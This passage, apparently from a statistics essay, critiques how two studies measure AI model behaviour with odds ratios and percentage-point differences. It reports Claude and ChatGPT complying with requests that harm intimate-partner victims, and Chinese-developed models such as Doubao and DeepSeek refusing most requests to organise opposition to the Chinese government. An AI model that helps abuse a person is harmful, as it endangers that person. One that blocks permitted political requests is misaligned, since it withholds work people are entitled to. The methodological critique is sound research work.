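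Claude's odds ratio depends heavily on its single harmful answer about a stranger. Without adjustment for the type of abuse, the odds ratio is 33. One more such answer would reduce it to 16, and one fewer would make it infinite. The risk difference would change only from 9.1 points to 8.8 or 9.4. Lyu and colleagues interpret the odds ratio of 36.9 as evidence that Claude treats the two relationships under different "governance regimes", which is too much to conclude from one harmful response in the reference group.

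A second experiment, which used 300 matched pairs of prompts that differed only in the description of the victim, provides better evidence. Claude complied 10.8 times as often when the victim was an intimate partner, and ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often. Lyu and colleagues chose these pairs mainly from scenarios that had already produced harmful answers, so the ratios do not describe the full set of prompts.

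### Curvature

The linear model's constant effect in percentage points is also hard to believe for single prompts when the rate is near zero or one. *Drawbacks of the Linear Probability Model*, an online teaching page, illustrates this with advertising, where raising a product's market share from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, probably costs more than raising it from 50% to 51%. The problem is less apparent, according to the page, when the analyst wants only the average change.

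The refusals of the Chinese-developed models illustrate both points. Adding up the coefficients of the simpler linear model in Liu and colleagues' paper gives a predicted refusal rate of 107% for requests to organise opposition to the Chinese government, averaged over topics and models. The effect of 62 points is also impossible for Doubao, which already refused 61% of the requests about foreign countries:

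| | Foreign country | China | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 61.1% | 98.6% | 37.5 points | 45 |
| DeepSeek | 11.1% | 90.3% | 79.2 points | 74 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 12.5% | 70.8% | 58.3 points | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.1% | 84.7% | 73.6 points | 44 |

The average of the four differences is still 62.2 points. Every language model received every request in each setting, so the errors in the predictions for particular models and requests cancel out. These errors may not cancel in unbalanced logs of real use.

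Doubao has the smallest effect in percentage points partly because its rate had little room to rise. Its odds ratio is about the same as Kimi's and well above Qwen's. Liu and colleagues observe that the models with larger effects from the China setting had smaller effects from organising others, and suggest that companies differ in which political restriction they emphasise. With only four models, one of which has a rate close to 100%, some of that pattern could come from measuring effects in percentage points.

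A constant odds ratio is also an assumption. The odds ratios in the table range from 17 to 74. Doubao answered only one of the 72 requests about China. If it had refused that one too, its odds ratio would be infinite, while its effect in percentage points would rise from 37.5 to 38.9.
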